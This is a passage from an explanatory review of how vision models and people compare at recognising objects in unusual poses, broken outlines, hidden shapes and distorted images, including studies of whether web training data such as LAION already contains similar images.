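These losses come from extreme poses, and ordinary changes of viewpoint cause much smaller ones. Abbas and Deny also tested their networks on frames from videos that people filmed while walking around everyday objects. The networks scored on average only 5.2 points lower on these frames than on ImageNetV2, and four networks trained on very large datasets lost almost nothing.

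### People and models on the same unusual poses

The two surveys didn't test people, but Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) did, in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They used 51 objects, each from a different ImageNet category. They rendered each object without a background in 180 random rotations and had Noisy Student label the images. For each object, they then picked an upright view, a rotated view that Noisy Student had recognised and a rotated view that it had not. Six objects had no view of the last kind because Noisy Student recognised all 180 rotations, so the final set had 147 images: 51 upright, 51 rotated and recognised, and 45 rotated and not recognised.

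Each question in the test offered two names for a picture, one of them correct. The wrong name was Noisy Student's mistaken answer or, if the model had been right, usually its second guess. For example, one picture of a stretcher had the choices "stretcher" and "matchstick". Random guessing would get 50% right.

The 24 participants were students in Finland. Twelve saw each image for 40 milliseconds and twelve for 150, followed in both cases by half a second of flickering noise. They then repeated the test with the same images and no time limit, and needed about two seconds per image. Ollikka and colleagues gave the same choices to five vision-only networks and seven vision-language models. They left out Noisy Student because they had used it to help select the images.

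| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP (a successor to CLIP) | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| SWAG (best vision-only network) | 100% | 70.1% |
| Five vision-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
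| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With enough time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones, while the vision-only networks lost more than 30 points. With only two choices, SWAG's 70.1% is also less than it seems, since a model that recognised 40% of the images and guessed the rest would score the same. (Claude 3 Opus could fall below 50% because the researchers counted any answer other than the two names as wrong.)

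The five networks got between 91% and 100% right when the researchers turned the same objects by no more than ten degrees, so the computer-generated look of the images doesn't explain the networks' failures.

A more serious objection is that nearly half of the rotated images were in the test because a neural network had failed on them. Other networks tend to fail on the same images, so this selection favours people. Ollikka and colleagues address this by looking only at the rotated images that Noisy Student had recognised. People still scored close to 100% on these, while SWAG scored 82% and the five networks averaged 80%. On the other rotated images, the networks averaged 54%, barely better than guessing.

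The reply is convincing, because images that one network has already recognised should be easier for other networks too. If anything, this half of the test favours the networks, and people still beat the best of them by almost 20 points. Some of the bias remains in the wrong names, since other networks are likely to choose Noisy Student's second guess more often than people do. On a fair random sample of poses, the gap would probably be smaller than the 29 points between people and SWAG on all the rotated images, but still clear.

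Gemini 1.5 Flash was the exception, only 1.2 points behind people, which is about one image in a test of this size. It did almost as well on the images that Noisy Student had failed to recognise. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that vision-language models may benefit from reading the two names before they answer. People can also look at the picture again with "stretcher" in mind, whereas a vision-only network scores its usual 1,000 categories without knowing the choices. But Claude was also given the names and did badly, so the names alone can't explain Gemini's result. The researchers also mention different training data as a possible reason.

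A model had roughly matched people on this test by 2024, so unusual poses are a problem that machines can solve. It is unclear how many current models solve it, and a brief search in October 2026 found no retest of these images with models released in 2026.

### What people gain from a longer look

The 2021 benchmark left open how much a longer look would help people. Their accuracy on rotated objects rose from 69.8% with 40 milliseconds of viewing to 88.4% with 150, and to 98.9% with no time limit. For upright objects, 150 milliseconds was enough.

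Whether people or models do better therefore depends on how long people see the image. At 40 milliseconds, people are level with SWAG. At 150 milliseconds, they are 18 points ahead of SWAG and slightly ahead of GPT-4o, but nine points behind Gemini 1.5 Flash. With unlimited time, they match Gemini. A test with a single short exposure, like the one in 2021, would probably have shown Gemini to be better than people at recognising unusual poses.

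Ollikka and colleagues discuss several reasons why people need the time. The brain may need longer to collect enough evidence from a difficult picture. It may also rely on feedback within the visual system, which seems to start about 80 milliseconds after the image appears, so a mask at 40 milliseconds would interrupt it. Eye movements could help as well, but they start too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds. The vision-only networks always do the same amount of processing, so they gain nothing from a longer exposure.

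People's errors at 40 milliseconds suggest that they work differently from a network that processes each image in a single pass. The five vision-only networks failed on similar images to one another, but error consistency between networks and people was significantly lower. All of the networks labelled a stretcher "matchstick", perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while most people got it right. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, which has much the same overall shape as a lampshade. The networks recognised it, probably from the fine pattern on its body. These examples fit the idea that people depend more on overall structure and networks more on detail, but the researchers chose them by inspection and did not vary structure and detail separately.

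### Matching objects across viewpoints

A model may fail to name an upside-down lawnmower because it has rarely seen the underside of one. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by not asking for names. Its benchmark, MOCHI, uses three pictures at a time. Two show the same object from different viewpoints, and the observer has to find the third, which shows a different object. Some objects are familiar, such as chairs, and others are abstract shapes with no name.

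More than 500 people completed about 35,000 trials with over 2,000 sets of pictures. In the main version, the pictures stayed on the screen until the participant answered, for up to ten seconds. The researchers put all scores on a scale from chance to perfect:

score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On this scale, people scored 78%. The best model, the largest version of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, scored 44%. These scores correspond to about 85% and 63% correct answers in a choice between three pictures. The best CLIP model scored 33%. MAE models, which learn by filling in missing parts of images, did no better than guessing.

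The models even had some help, since the researchers trained a small classifier on similar sets of pictures to read out each model's answer. Scores rose slowly with model size in the DINOv2 and CLIP families. DINOv2's score rose from about 32% to 44% with thirteen times as many parameters. People also spent longer on the sets that DINOv2 got wrong, which fits the evidence that extra viewing time gives people an advantage.

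This gap closed in February 2026, at least for one specialised model. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) tested VGGT, a transformer trained on sets of pictures that show the same scene from different places. It learns to predict where the camera was and how far away each point is, and it estimates how certain each distance is. They used this certainty to find the odd picture out. The certainty should be lower when two pictures show different objects, because nothing in one corresponds to anything in the other.

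VGGT, which was not trained on the task, scored 83.0% on the same scale and people scored 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model's certainty also predicted which sets people would find difficult, with a correlation of 0.83 after the researchers sorted the trials into 30 groups.

DINOv2-Large, which provides VGGT's first processing stage, scored only 28.5% in this study. VGGT's additional training on multiple views evidently helped a great deal, but VGGT also processes two pictures together and can compare them point by point, whereas DINOv2 describes each picture separately. VGGT's success shows that a general transformer can learn to match shapes across viewpoints as well as people do when trained on pictures of the same scene from several sides. VGGT does not name objects, however, and its success doesn't show that a larger collection of unrelated web photographs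 would have had the same effect.

General chat models may still have difficulty with such comparisons. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) tested people and models on 615 pairs of views. Each pair shows a scene from two viewpoints, with one object that does not fit the change of viewpoint. The task was to pick out that object, which the models could not do, according to the paper's title.

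### Broken outlines

People can recognise a drawing of a pan even if someone has erased most of the line. The visual system joins the separate pieces into one outline, which vision scientists call contour integration. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in 50 people and 1,038 models.

They began with photographs of 48 everyday objects in twelve categories and replaced each object's outline with separate elements. The number of elements varied over nine levels, from 12% to 100% of the most that would fit without overlapping. Half of the participants saw dots, and the other half saw short dashes that followed the direction of the outline. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. The hardest pictures came first so that nobody could recognise a sparse outline by remembering the full one. Guessing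 among the twelve categories would be right 8.3% of the time.

In the first test, Lonnqvist and colleagues used models with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which could answer without further training. In the second, they trained a new final layer for each model on 120 other fragmented pictures at each level. The table gives typical accuracies for people and for models that other laboratories had pretrained, calculated from the curves the researchers fitted to their results.

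| Elements shown | People | Models with a new final layer | Models without further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

People do much better as elements are added, while the average model improves far less. Without further training, most models did hardly better than guessing, even though they recognised complete outlines and ordinary photographs about as well as people. With a new final layer, the average model was level with people on the sparsest pictures but fell far behind on the fuller ones. (The paper's introduction describes models as barely above chance at the 35% level even after this training, which doesn't fit its own curve.)

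Accuracy differed greatly between models. It correlated strongly with the size of the training set (0.81 among all 1,038 models with a new final layer). The correlation with computation per image was 0.33, and architecture mattered relatively little. Models began to approach human accuracy only with about five billion training images. GPT-4o came close to human accuracy without any extra training.

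This is some of the best evidence that scale can improve the recognition of global structure, but the correlation should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers trained 514 of the models themselves, some on only a few hundred images, so part of the correlation reflects the fact that badly trained models recognise very little. The models with the largest training sets also came from other laboratories and differed in more than their data.

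People recognised objects more easily from dashes than from dots, because a dash shows which way the outline continues. On average, models also did better with dashes, but by a smaller margin, which tended to be larger in models with larger training sets (correlation of 0.59). Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that models can learn contour integration from data, without a special mechanism for it. They also trained small ResNets directly on fragmented pictures. Those networks got better at recognising broken outlines and developed a stronger shape bias than the network trained on repainted photographs, but they became slightly worse at recognising ordinary colour images.

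### Shapes hidden in a scene

A broken outline appears on an empty background, so there is nothing else in the picture to recognise. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) made the task harder by building the shape out of other recognisable things. To create their benchmark, IllusionBench, they gave an image generator a black and white shape and a description of a scene, such as an ocean or a medieval village. The generator arranged the scene so that its light and dark areas formed the shape. One set of 6,864 pictures hides everyday objects from 16 categories, and two other sets hide company logos and simple icons.

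Sixty people labelled samples from the three sets and got between 95.6% and 97.2% right. Most of the vision-language models named the hidden shape in only 10% to 30% of the pictures. GPT-4o did best on all three sets, but even the leading models scored below 40%, according to Hemmat's summary of the work (2024). Nearly all the models were better at naming the scene than the shape.

These figures aren't directly comparable. Hemmat and colleagues collected the human answers only to check that people can see the shapes, and they gave people instructions with several solved examples, while the models received only a question. This difference in instructions probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because giving some open models up to eight solved examples had mixed effects and did little to stop them from naming the scene.

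IllusionBench's scoring is fairer to models than that of the cue-conflict test, where naming the texture counts against the shape. In IllusionBench, a model can name both the scene and the shape and get credit for each, so the low scores suggest that the models often failed to detect the shape at all.

*SemVink* (2025) helped clarify why models fail. It tested eleven models on pictures with hidden words and objects. At full size, the models generally failed to find them, even with hints, better prompts or solved examples. When the researchers shrank the pictures to 32 to 128 pixels, the models tested this way got 91% to 100% right, with o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro making no mistakes.

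Shrinking a picture removes fine detail and leaves the large areas of light and dark. The models could evidently recognise the shapes but did not pick them out while the houses and trees were clearly visible. This is a much narrower failure than the IllusionBench scores suggest, and a system that can resize a picture before answering might avoid it. But people do not need the picture shrunk, so they and the models do differ in how they deal with it at full size.

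A different kind of training may also reduce the problem. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) tested networks whose training imitates how a child's vision develops. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7% of IllusionBench pictures, only slightly more than the 6.25% expected from guessing among 16 shapes. The internal representations of ResNet-50, CLIP and a network trained on repainted photographs mostly grouped the pictures by scene. Only the networks with the child-like training clearly grouped them by shape.

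Models struggle with abstract shapes even when the shapes aren't hidden in this way. *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that leading models were well below human level at recognising shapes, and much worse with abstract shapes than with those of familiar objects. Perhaps the models rely on knowing what an object is, which doesn't help with abstract shapes.

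### Blurred, stretched and flipped pictures in 2026

Newer vision-language models can also fail after changes that seem minor. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. They altered images in 49 ways, most at three strengths, and asked the models multiple-choice questions about the altered images. The main comparison covers nine of the models on MMBench, whose questions depend heavily on the image.

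How strong a change looked was a poor guide to the damage it did. Making pictures much darker lowered the models' scores by 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which shifts pixels over short distances as frosted glass does, lowered them by 8.1. The largest losses came from resampling (changing a picture's resolution) and from geometric distortions such as elastic stretching. One model lost as much as 34 points this way, compared with 48 when the researchers removed the picture altogether. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

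Most of the mild changes did little harm, so the models were not fragile in general. Saxena and colleagues describe them as good at meaning but weak at spatial structure, which broadly agrees with the results on poses and hidden shapes. However, the nine models were fairly small, at 4 to 30 billion parameters, and included none of the leading commercial systems.

*VLM-RobustBench* also has no human baseline. It measures how much accuracy models lose compared with their own performance on clean pictures, so it can't show whether people would lose less. People would probably cope well with mild glass blur. It is harder to predict how they would handle another harmful change, flipping the picture upside down, which lowered models' accuracy more than 39 of the 42 graded changes did at full strength. Flipping also turns any writing upside down and reverses the correct answer to a question about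 what is above or below, so some of the errors may not be failures of recognition.

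## 2023 to 2025: had web-trained models already seen such images?

An image is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular training set. Geirhos and colleagues designed their 17 image sets to test models trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs. Web-scale datasets also contain drawings, paintings, cartoons and artistically altered photographs. If a web-trained model recognises sketches well, it may have learned from many sketches. Its score would then be little evidence of how well it recognises images in a new style.

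To test this objection, researchers have to remove images such as sketches from the training data, retrain the model and measure how far its accuracy falls. The presence of sketches on the web is not enough to prove it, because a model that trained on sketches might have recognised them just as well without that training.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote to their 2021 paper that the boundary between familiar and OOD images is blurry for models trained on large proprietary datasets. They thought CLIP had probably seen more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than an ImageNet model, but was unlikely to have seen many eidolon or cue-conflict images. This was an informed guess, since OpenAI's training images are not public.

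Later researchers therefore worked with LAION, an open collection of web images. A copy of CLIP trained on about 400 million LAION images is almost as accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs as OpenAI's original (62.9% against 63.4%). *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows that LAION also contains common distortions such as blur, so the objection extends beyond artistic styles.

### How closely LAION resembles the test images

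Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, began by measuring how much the training images resemble the test images. They used a trained CLIP model, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures with similar content and style get similar embeddings. The similarity of two pictures is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings a and b:

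similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The similarity score ranges from −1 to 1, and identical pictures score 1. For each test image, the researchers found the most similar picture in LAION and in ImageNet's training set.

The results supported the first part of the objection. For 98% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, the source of the sketches in the human benchmark, the closest match was in LAION rather than in ImageNet. The figure was 88% for ImageNet-R, the set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, but 17% for the ordinary ImageNet test photographs. Of the 50,889 sketches, 1,553 had a near-duplicate in LAION, compared with 18 in ImageNet.

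CLIP was also more accurate on sketches with closer matches. It recognised 35% of those whose best match had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-exact copy in LAION. This correlation does not prove that the matches helped, because sketches with many lookalikes online may also be clearer and more typical, and so easier for any model to recognise.

Removing images gave more direct evidence. When the researchers deleted the 50 to 150 million LAION images most similar to the test sketches, accuracy fell much more than when they deleted the same number at random. Deleting the 100 million least similar images hardly changed accuracy. Similarity therefore affects accuracy, but deleting a quarter or more of the training set also removes many images that are not close matches.

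### Removing the closest matches

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then removed images much more selectively. ImageNet also contains pictures that somewhat resemble the test images, so they aimed to make LAION no more similar to each test image than ImageNet is. They did this in five steps:

1. Remove duplicates within LAION, which halves it to about 200 million images with little loss of accuracy.
2. Add ImageNet's training photographs, so that the two datasets share the closest matches that ImageNet offers.
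3. For each test image, record its similarity to the closest ImageNet photograph.
4. Delete every LAION image that is more similar to the test image than that.
5. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images.

They repeated the procedure for each of six test sets and then for all six together. The table shows the share of test images that CLIP classified correctly.

| Test set | LAION images removed | Before removal | After removal for this set | After removal for all six |
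|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ordinary photographs) | 377,340 | 68.7% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 274,325 | 59.7% | 59.8% | 58.6% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that ResNet-50s get wrong) | 138,852 | 23.3% | 23.0% | 22.2% |
| ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds and viewpoints) | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 5,735,749 | 72.9% | 69.5% | 67.9% |
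| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% | 44.1% |

Accuracy fell by 5.4 points on sketches and 3.4 points on renditions, and hardly changed on the four sets of photographs. Removing the matches for all six sets at once took out 12.4 million images, or about 6% of the training set, and cost a little more. (The paper's text reports a drop on all six sets, but its table shows a slight rise on ObjectNet.)

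Even without close matches in its training set, CLIP recognised sketches far more accurately than ImageNet models do. It recognised 44.8% of them, compared with 50.2% when the close matches were included. According to the trend that defines effective robustness, an ImageNet model equally accurate on ordinary photographs would recognise only about 14%. The close matches therefore account for about five points of CLIP's roughly 36-point lead.

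Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that high similarity between training and test images cannot by itself explain CLIP's performance, and that other properties of LAION must contribute. They could not guarantee that they had found every close match, because they used CLIP itself to measure similarity, but a larger CLIP model gave strongly correlated results.

A bigger limitation is that the procedure controls only how close the nearest training image can be, not how many images lie nearly as close. After the researchers removed the images closest to the test sketches, LAION still had about 8.9 million images just below the limit, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. Some of these may well have been sketches. The researchers pointed out that sketches of other animals and objects remained in the training set, and left open whether CLIP had learned from them how to recognise a sketch of a dog.

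### Removing a whole style

A year later, the same five researchers and two others excluded images from the training data by style. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) sorted LAION into natural images, mostly photographs, and renditions, such as sketches, paintings and graphics.

The 2023 study had warned that the boundaries of a style are hard to draw. The researchers now drew them by texture, counting pictures that preserve fine texture as natural and those with flat or simplified textures as renditions. A third label, "ambiguous", covered mixed and unclear cases, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible back. One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images this way. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original for 93%.

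The researchers used 13,000 of these images to train programs to pick out natural images and renditions from the whole collection. They made the programs strict enough that about 98% of the images accepted into each group belonged there. This produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million, and left out nearly two thirds of the collection.

By the same strict standard, only 0.4% of ImageNet's training images, about 5,000, are renditions. The ImageNet models in the early comparisons were therefore trained on few sketches and paintings, whereas a model trained on LAION is exposed to millions.

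The test sets also needed sorting. For example, 49 of 1,000 pictures sampled from ImageNet-Sketch were natural images, which a model trained on photographs could recognise without being able to recognise sketches. The researchers removed such pictures, then trained CLIP from scratch on each of four datasets of about 57 million images. The table gives its average accuracy on five natural test sets and seven rendition test sets.

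| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained only on natural images was slightly more accurate on natural images than the model trained on a random sample, but less than half as accurate on renditions. Its effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R was also much lower. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP generalises only about as well as ImageNet models when it is trained on one kind of image.

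One possible flaw is that LAION-Natural may show different objects from the random sample, since the researchers did not control for this. But if LAION-Natural lacked some objects, accuracy should also have fallen on natural images of largely the same classes, and it did not.

A modest share of renditions seems to be enough. Only about 8% to 14% of the random sample were renditions, yet it did almost as well as the mixtures with 23% and 28%. (Some of its many ambiguous images also contain drawn elements, which may have helped.)

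Further experiments varied the mixture more widely. Adding renditions to a fixed set of natural images raised accuracy on renditions far more efficiently than adding more natural images did. Models trained on more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy, so CLIP does learn something useful about drawings from photographs. The best overall mixture is less clear, because the paper recommends one to three natural images per rendition in its text but one to three renditions per natural image in a figure caption.

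CLIP models trained without any renditions kept their usual effective robustness on natural test sets such as ObjectNet and ImageNetV2. CLIP's advantage on new viewpoints and backgrounds therefore does not come from seeing drawings. It could still come from having seen similar viewpoints and backgrounds in training, because web photographs presumably show objects from many more angles and in many more places than ImageNet does.

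The loss on renditions was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million. This suggests that more photographs would not remove it, although OpenAI's CLIP trained on seven times as many images as the largest model in the experiment. The study also leaves open what happens with blur and noise, because LAION-Natural still contains blurry and grainy photographs. The labelling rules counted these as natural if they kept enough texture.

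### What each study removed

The two studies' results differ because the researchers removed different images from the training data. Deleting 12 million images that resembled the test sets reduced accuracy only slightly, while training without renditions more than halved accuracy on renditions.

Suppose a test contains a single picture, a pencil sketch of a dog, and its closest match in ImageNet has a similarity of 0.60. The table shows what would happen to five training images (the similarities are invented).

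| Training image | Similarity to the test sketch | Removed as a close match (2023) | Removed as a rendition (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the test sketch | 0.96 | Yes | Yes |
| Another sketch of a dog | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| Sketch of a cat | 0.50 | No | Yes |
| Sketch of a teapot | 0.35 | No | Yes |
| Photograph of a dog | 0.45 | No | No |

After the first kind of removal, the model can still use the cat and teapot drawings to learn how pencil lines represent an object, and the photograph to learn what a dog looks like. After the second kind, it has only the photograph to learn from.

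By Mayilvahanan and colleagues' strict count, the dataset from 2023 still contained about 12 million of LAION's 16 million clear renditions, while the random sample that did well in 2024 contained only about 4.5 million. The 2023 model therefore had more than enough renditions to learn from, which probably explains why its accuracy fell so little.

The 2024 paper describes its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 result. It does challenge the broader claim that CLIP generalises well to styles outside its training data. But the 2023 study's narrower finding, that CLIP does not depend mainly on close matches to the test images, still holds.

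### From sketches of cats to sketches of dogs

If CLIP can recognise a sketch of a dog after seeing only photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, it is doing more than recalling its training images. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training CLIP models on photographs of all the objects in the test, along with pictures from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes in several styles. The four other styles in the table are clip art, infographics, paintings and quick doodles. The datasets in each comparison were similar in size.

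| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the tested classes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

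Surprisingly, training on sketches of other DomainNet classes did not help. In the test, the model had to choose among all DomainNet classes, including those it had already seen as sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected it had learned that a sketch always shows one of those classes. To check, they trained it on sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers, and accuracy rose by eight or nine points.

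The best model that had never seen a sketch of the tested classes reached 36.9%. This closed about 17 points of the 25-point gap between training on photographs alone and training that included such sketches. CLIP can therefore at least partly combine what it has learned about a style with what it has learned about an object. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this ability may also explain the small losses in the 2023 experiment.

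CLIP does not always manage to combine a style and an object that it has seen only separately. It recognised 50.7% of quick doodles when its training included doodles of the same classes, but only 1.7% when the only doodles in training were of other classes. Internally, it processed doodles more separately from the other styles, which may be why its knowledge about objects did not carry over. The training sets in these experiments were small, from about half a million to ten million images, so web-scale models might combine styles and objects better.

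This matters in practice to model developers because a deployed system may encounter images in a style that its training data lacks. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) describes a way to simulate this without training a model from scratch, by making an existing CLIP model forget some of the styles it was probably trained on.

### What "out-of-distribution" could mean for people

The same objection could apply to people, who have also seen drawings and blurred pictures before they enter the laboratory. Researchers cannot list every image a participant has seen, or test how the same person would perform had they never seen a drawing. Xu and colleagues argue that "out-of-distribution" has no clear meaning for people because they learn from a lifetime of varied experience, not from a finite, controlled training set.

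"Out-of-distribution" could refer to kinds of image a person has never seen. By that standard, eidolon images and phase noise are probably out-of-distribution for most people. Sketches, greyscale photographs and mild blur are not, since almost everyone knows them from picture books, old films and objects out of focus. Xu and colleagues instead define the term by how much an image lowers human accuracy. Researchers can measure this drop, but it reflects difficulty rather than novelty. For example, a heavily blurred photograph is hard to recognise even though blur is familiar, and a photograph with its colours swapped for their opposites is easy to recognise despite being unusual.

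Accuracy comparisons still have value even though people have no training set. They can test whether a machine now names the object in a sketch as reliably as a person, however each learned to do it. Comparing people with a web-trained model may even be fairer than comparing them with an ImageNet model, because people and web-trained models have both seen many drawings. Part of the gap before 2021 may have arisen because ImageNet models had seen fewer drawings than people.

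Whether a model has trained on similar images matters a great deal when judging if machines generalise as well as people. CLIP needed renditions in its training set to recognise renditions well, and it was trained on enormous numbers of them. Someone who looked at 100 new drawings every day for twenty years would see 730,000, less than a twentieth of the number of clear renditions in LAION. People may therefore need far fewer examples of a style, or none at all, but comparing the accuracy of people and models cannot show this.

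In the 2021 comparison, the objection is strongest for sketches, because researchers have shown that accuracy on them depends on seeing the style in training. People were still ahead of the models there, however. The objection may also apply to the models' win on stylized photographs, because the web contains many paintings and artistically filtered pictures. It matters less for greyscale and low-contrast images, where the human lead was small from the start.

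If Geirhos and colleagues were right that eidolon images are rare in web data, the models' wins on the three eidolon sets are better evidence than their other wins that they can handle something new. However, the two studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues and the one by Kempf and colleagues did not test their retrained models on the 17 sets, so no one has yet measured how much of the web-trained models' human-level accuracy depends on familiar images. A cleaner comparison would use distortions that are new to both the models and the participants.

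## 2025: a test built from distortions rare on the web

In July 2025, Li and colleagues presented LAION-C, a test that distorts photographs in six artificial ways that should be rare even among billions of web images. They concluded that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. How much this means depends on whether the distortions really are new to the models, and on the choice of models and people to compare.

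### Why ImageNet-C no longer served

For years, ImageNet-C was the standard test of robustness to distortions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it to measure how classifiers cope with everyday corruptions rather than alterations designed to mislead them. The usual version applies 15 corruptions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's validation photographs. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (such as fog) and digital effects (such as JPEG compression).

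This was a reasonable test for models trained on clean ImageNet photographs, but less so for models trained on the web. Li and colleagues searched LAION for the names of the corruptions and related concepts, and easily found similar pictures for all four groups. They did not count the pictures, so their search does not show how common they are. Drawings, which are plentiful in LAION, pose a similar problem.

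Scores on ImageNet-C had also levelled off. The models in the study averaged close to 60% accuracy or higher at every distortion strength. Such scores can't show whether the models had become good at handling unfamiliar distortions or had learned these particular ones from web images.

LAION-C was meant to separate good models more clearly. For nine models pretrained on two billion LAION images, the paper reports a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other OOD sets. The larger figure probably overstates how much the models differ. The four LAION-trained models with published averages score between 36% and 57%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Much of the 27-point spread therefore seems to come from mixing mild and strong distortions. Still, among 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, LAION-C reverses the order of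 roughly one pair in six.

ImageNet-C is still useful. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) applies it to models pretrained only on ImageNet. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that strong noise still lowers CLIP's accuracy, but only two of the 19 corruptions it examined did so consistently across different models, and both were types of noise.

### The six distortions

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Mildest to strongest | What it disrupts |
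|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Tiny pictures of matching colour replace square tiles | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide | Edges and textures |
| Glitched | Random regions slide sideways and the colour channels drift apart | 4 to 20 regions | Texture and overall arrangement |
| Vertical lines | Short, bent strokes in the local average colour redraw the picture | 224 to 60 columns of strokes | Contours and local detail |
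| Geometric shapes | Squares, circles and stars cover much of the picture | 150 to 1,000 shapes | The view of the object, and the colours |
| Stickers | Small patches from other photographs cover much of the picture | 100 to 1,200 patches | The view of the object |
| Luminance checkerboard | Neighbouring cells of a grid become brighter or darker | Brightness shifts of 50 to 255, on a scale of 255 | Consistent lighting |

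(The paper's text describes the mosaic numbers as the size of the grid, but a caption calls them tile sizes. Only the second reading fits the results, which get worse as the numbers rise.)

Each distortion tests an ability that matters for recognising objects. Mosaics and stickers contain small, recognisable pictures unrelated to the answer, so an observer has to take in the image as a whole. Glitches and vertical lines destroy the textures that many networks rely on. Geometric shapes test whether an observer can mentally complete a partly hidden object, which even infants can do. The checkerboard tests whether an observer can adjust to local differences in light.

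Models coped well with simpler distortions in early trials, so the researchers chose ones hard enough to challenge the models, which if anything favours people. The researchers also set the distortion strengths so that, at the highest level, either people or a base-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing.

The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set, and the researchers removed any that showed objects from more than one category. The test uses 273 photographs for each of 16 categories, which include fish, snakes, fruit and musical instruments as well as several from the 2021 benchmark. Six distortions, each at five strengths, turn these 4,368 photographs into 131,040 images.

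### Nineteen people with more time to look

Li and colleagues recruited 20 students and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The experiment took place in a dark room, much like the one in 2021, but each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2. Participants then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The longer viewing time largely answers the objection that people only got a glance, since it allows several eye movements and some time to think. The practice images had other distortions, so participants could not get used to the six test distortions beforehand.

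Each participant classified 600 images, half with one distortion and half with another, for a total of 11,400 trials. About six people saw each distortion, and each of them judged 60 images at each strength.

The machines tested were 58 vision models and two chat assistants from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper lists detailed scores for 16 of the vision models. The chat assistants classified a smaller sample of 48,000 distorted images. Their prompt included examples for each category and an instruction to guess if unsure.

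### Accuracy by distortion

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. The columns for "16 models" are calculated from the published scores of individual vision models.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Average of 16 models | Best of 16 models | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 40.6 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 46.6 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
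| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 39.2 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 38.6 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 21.8 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
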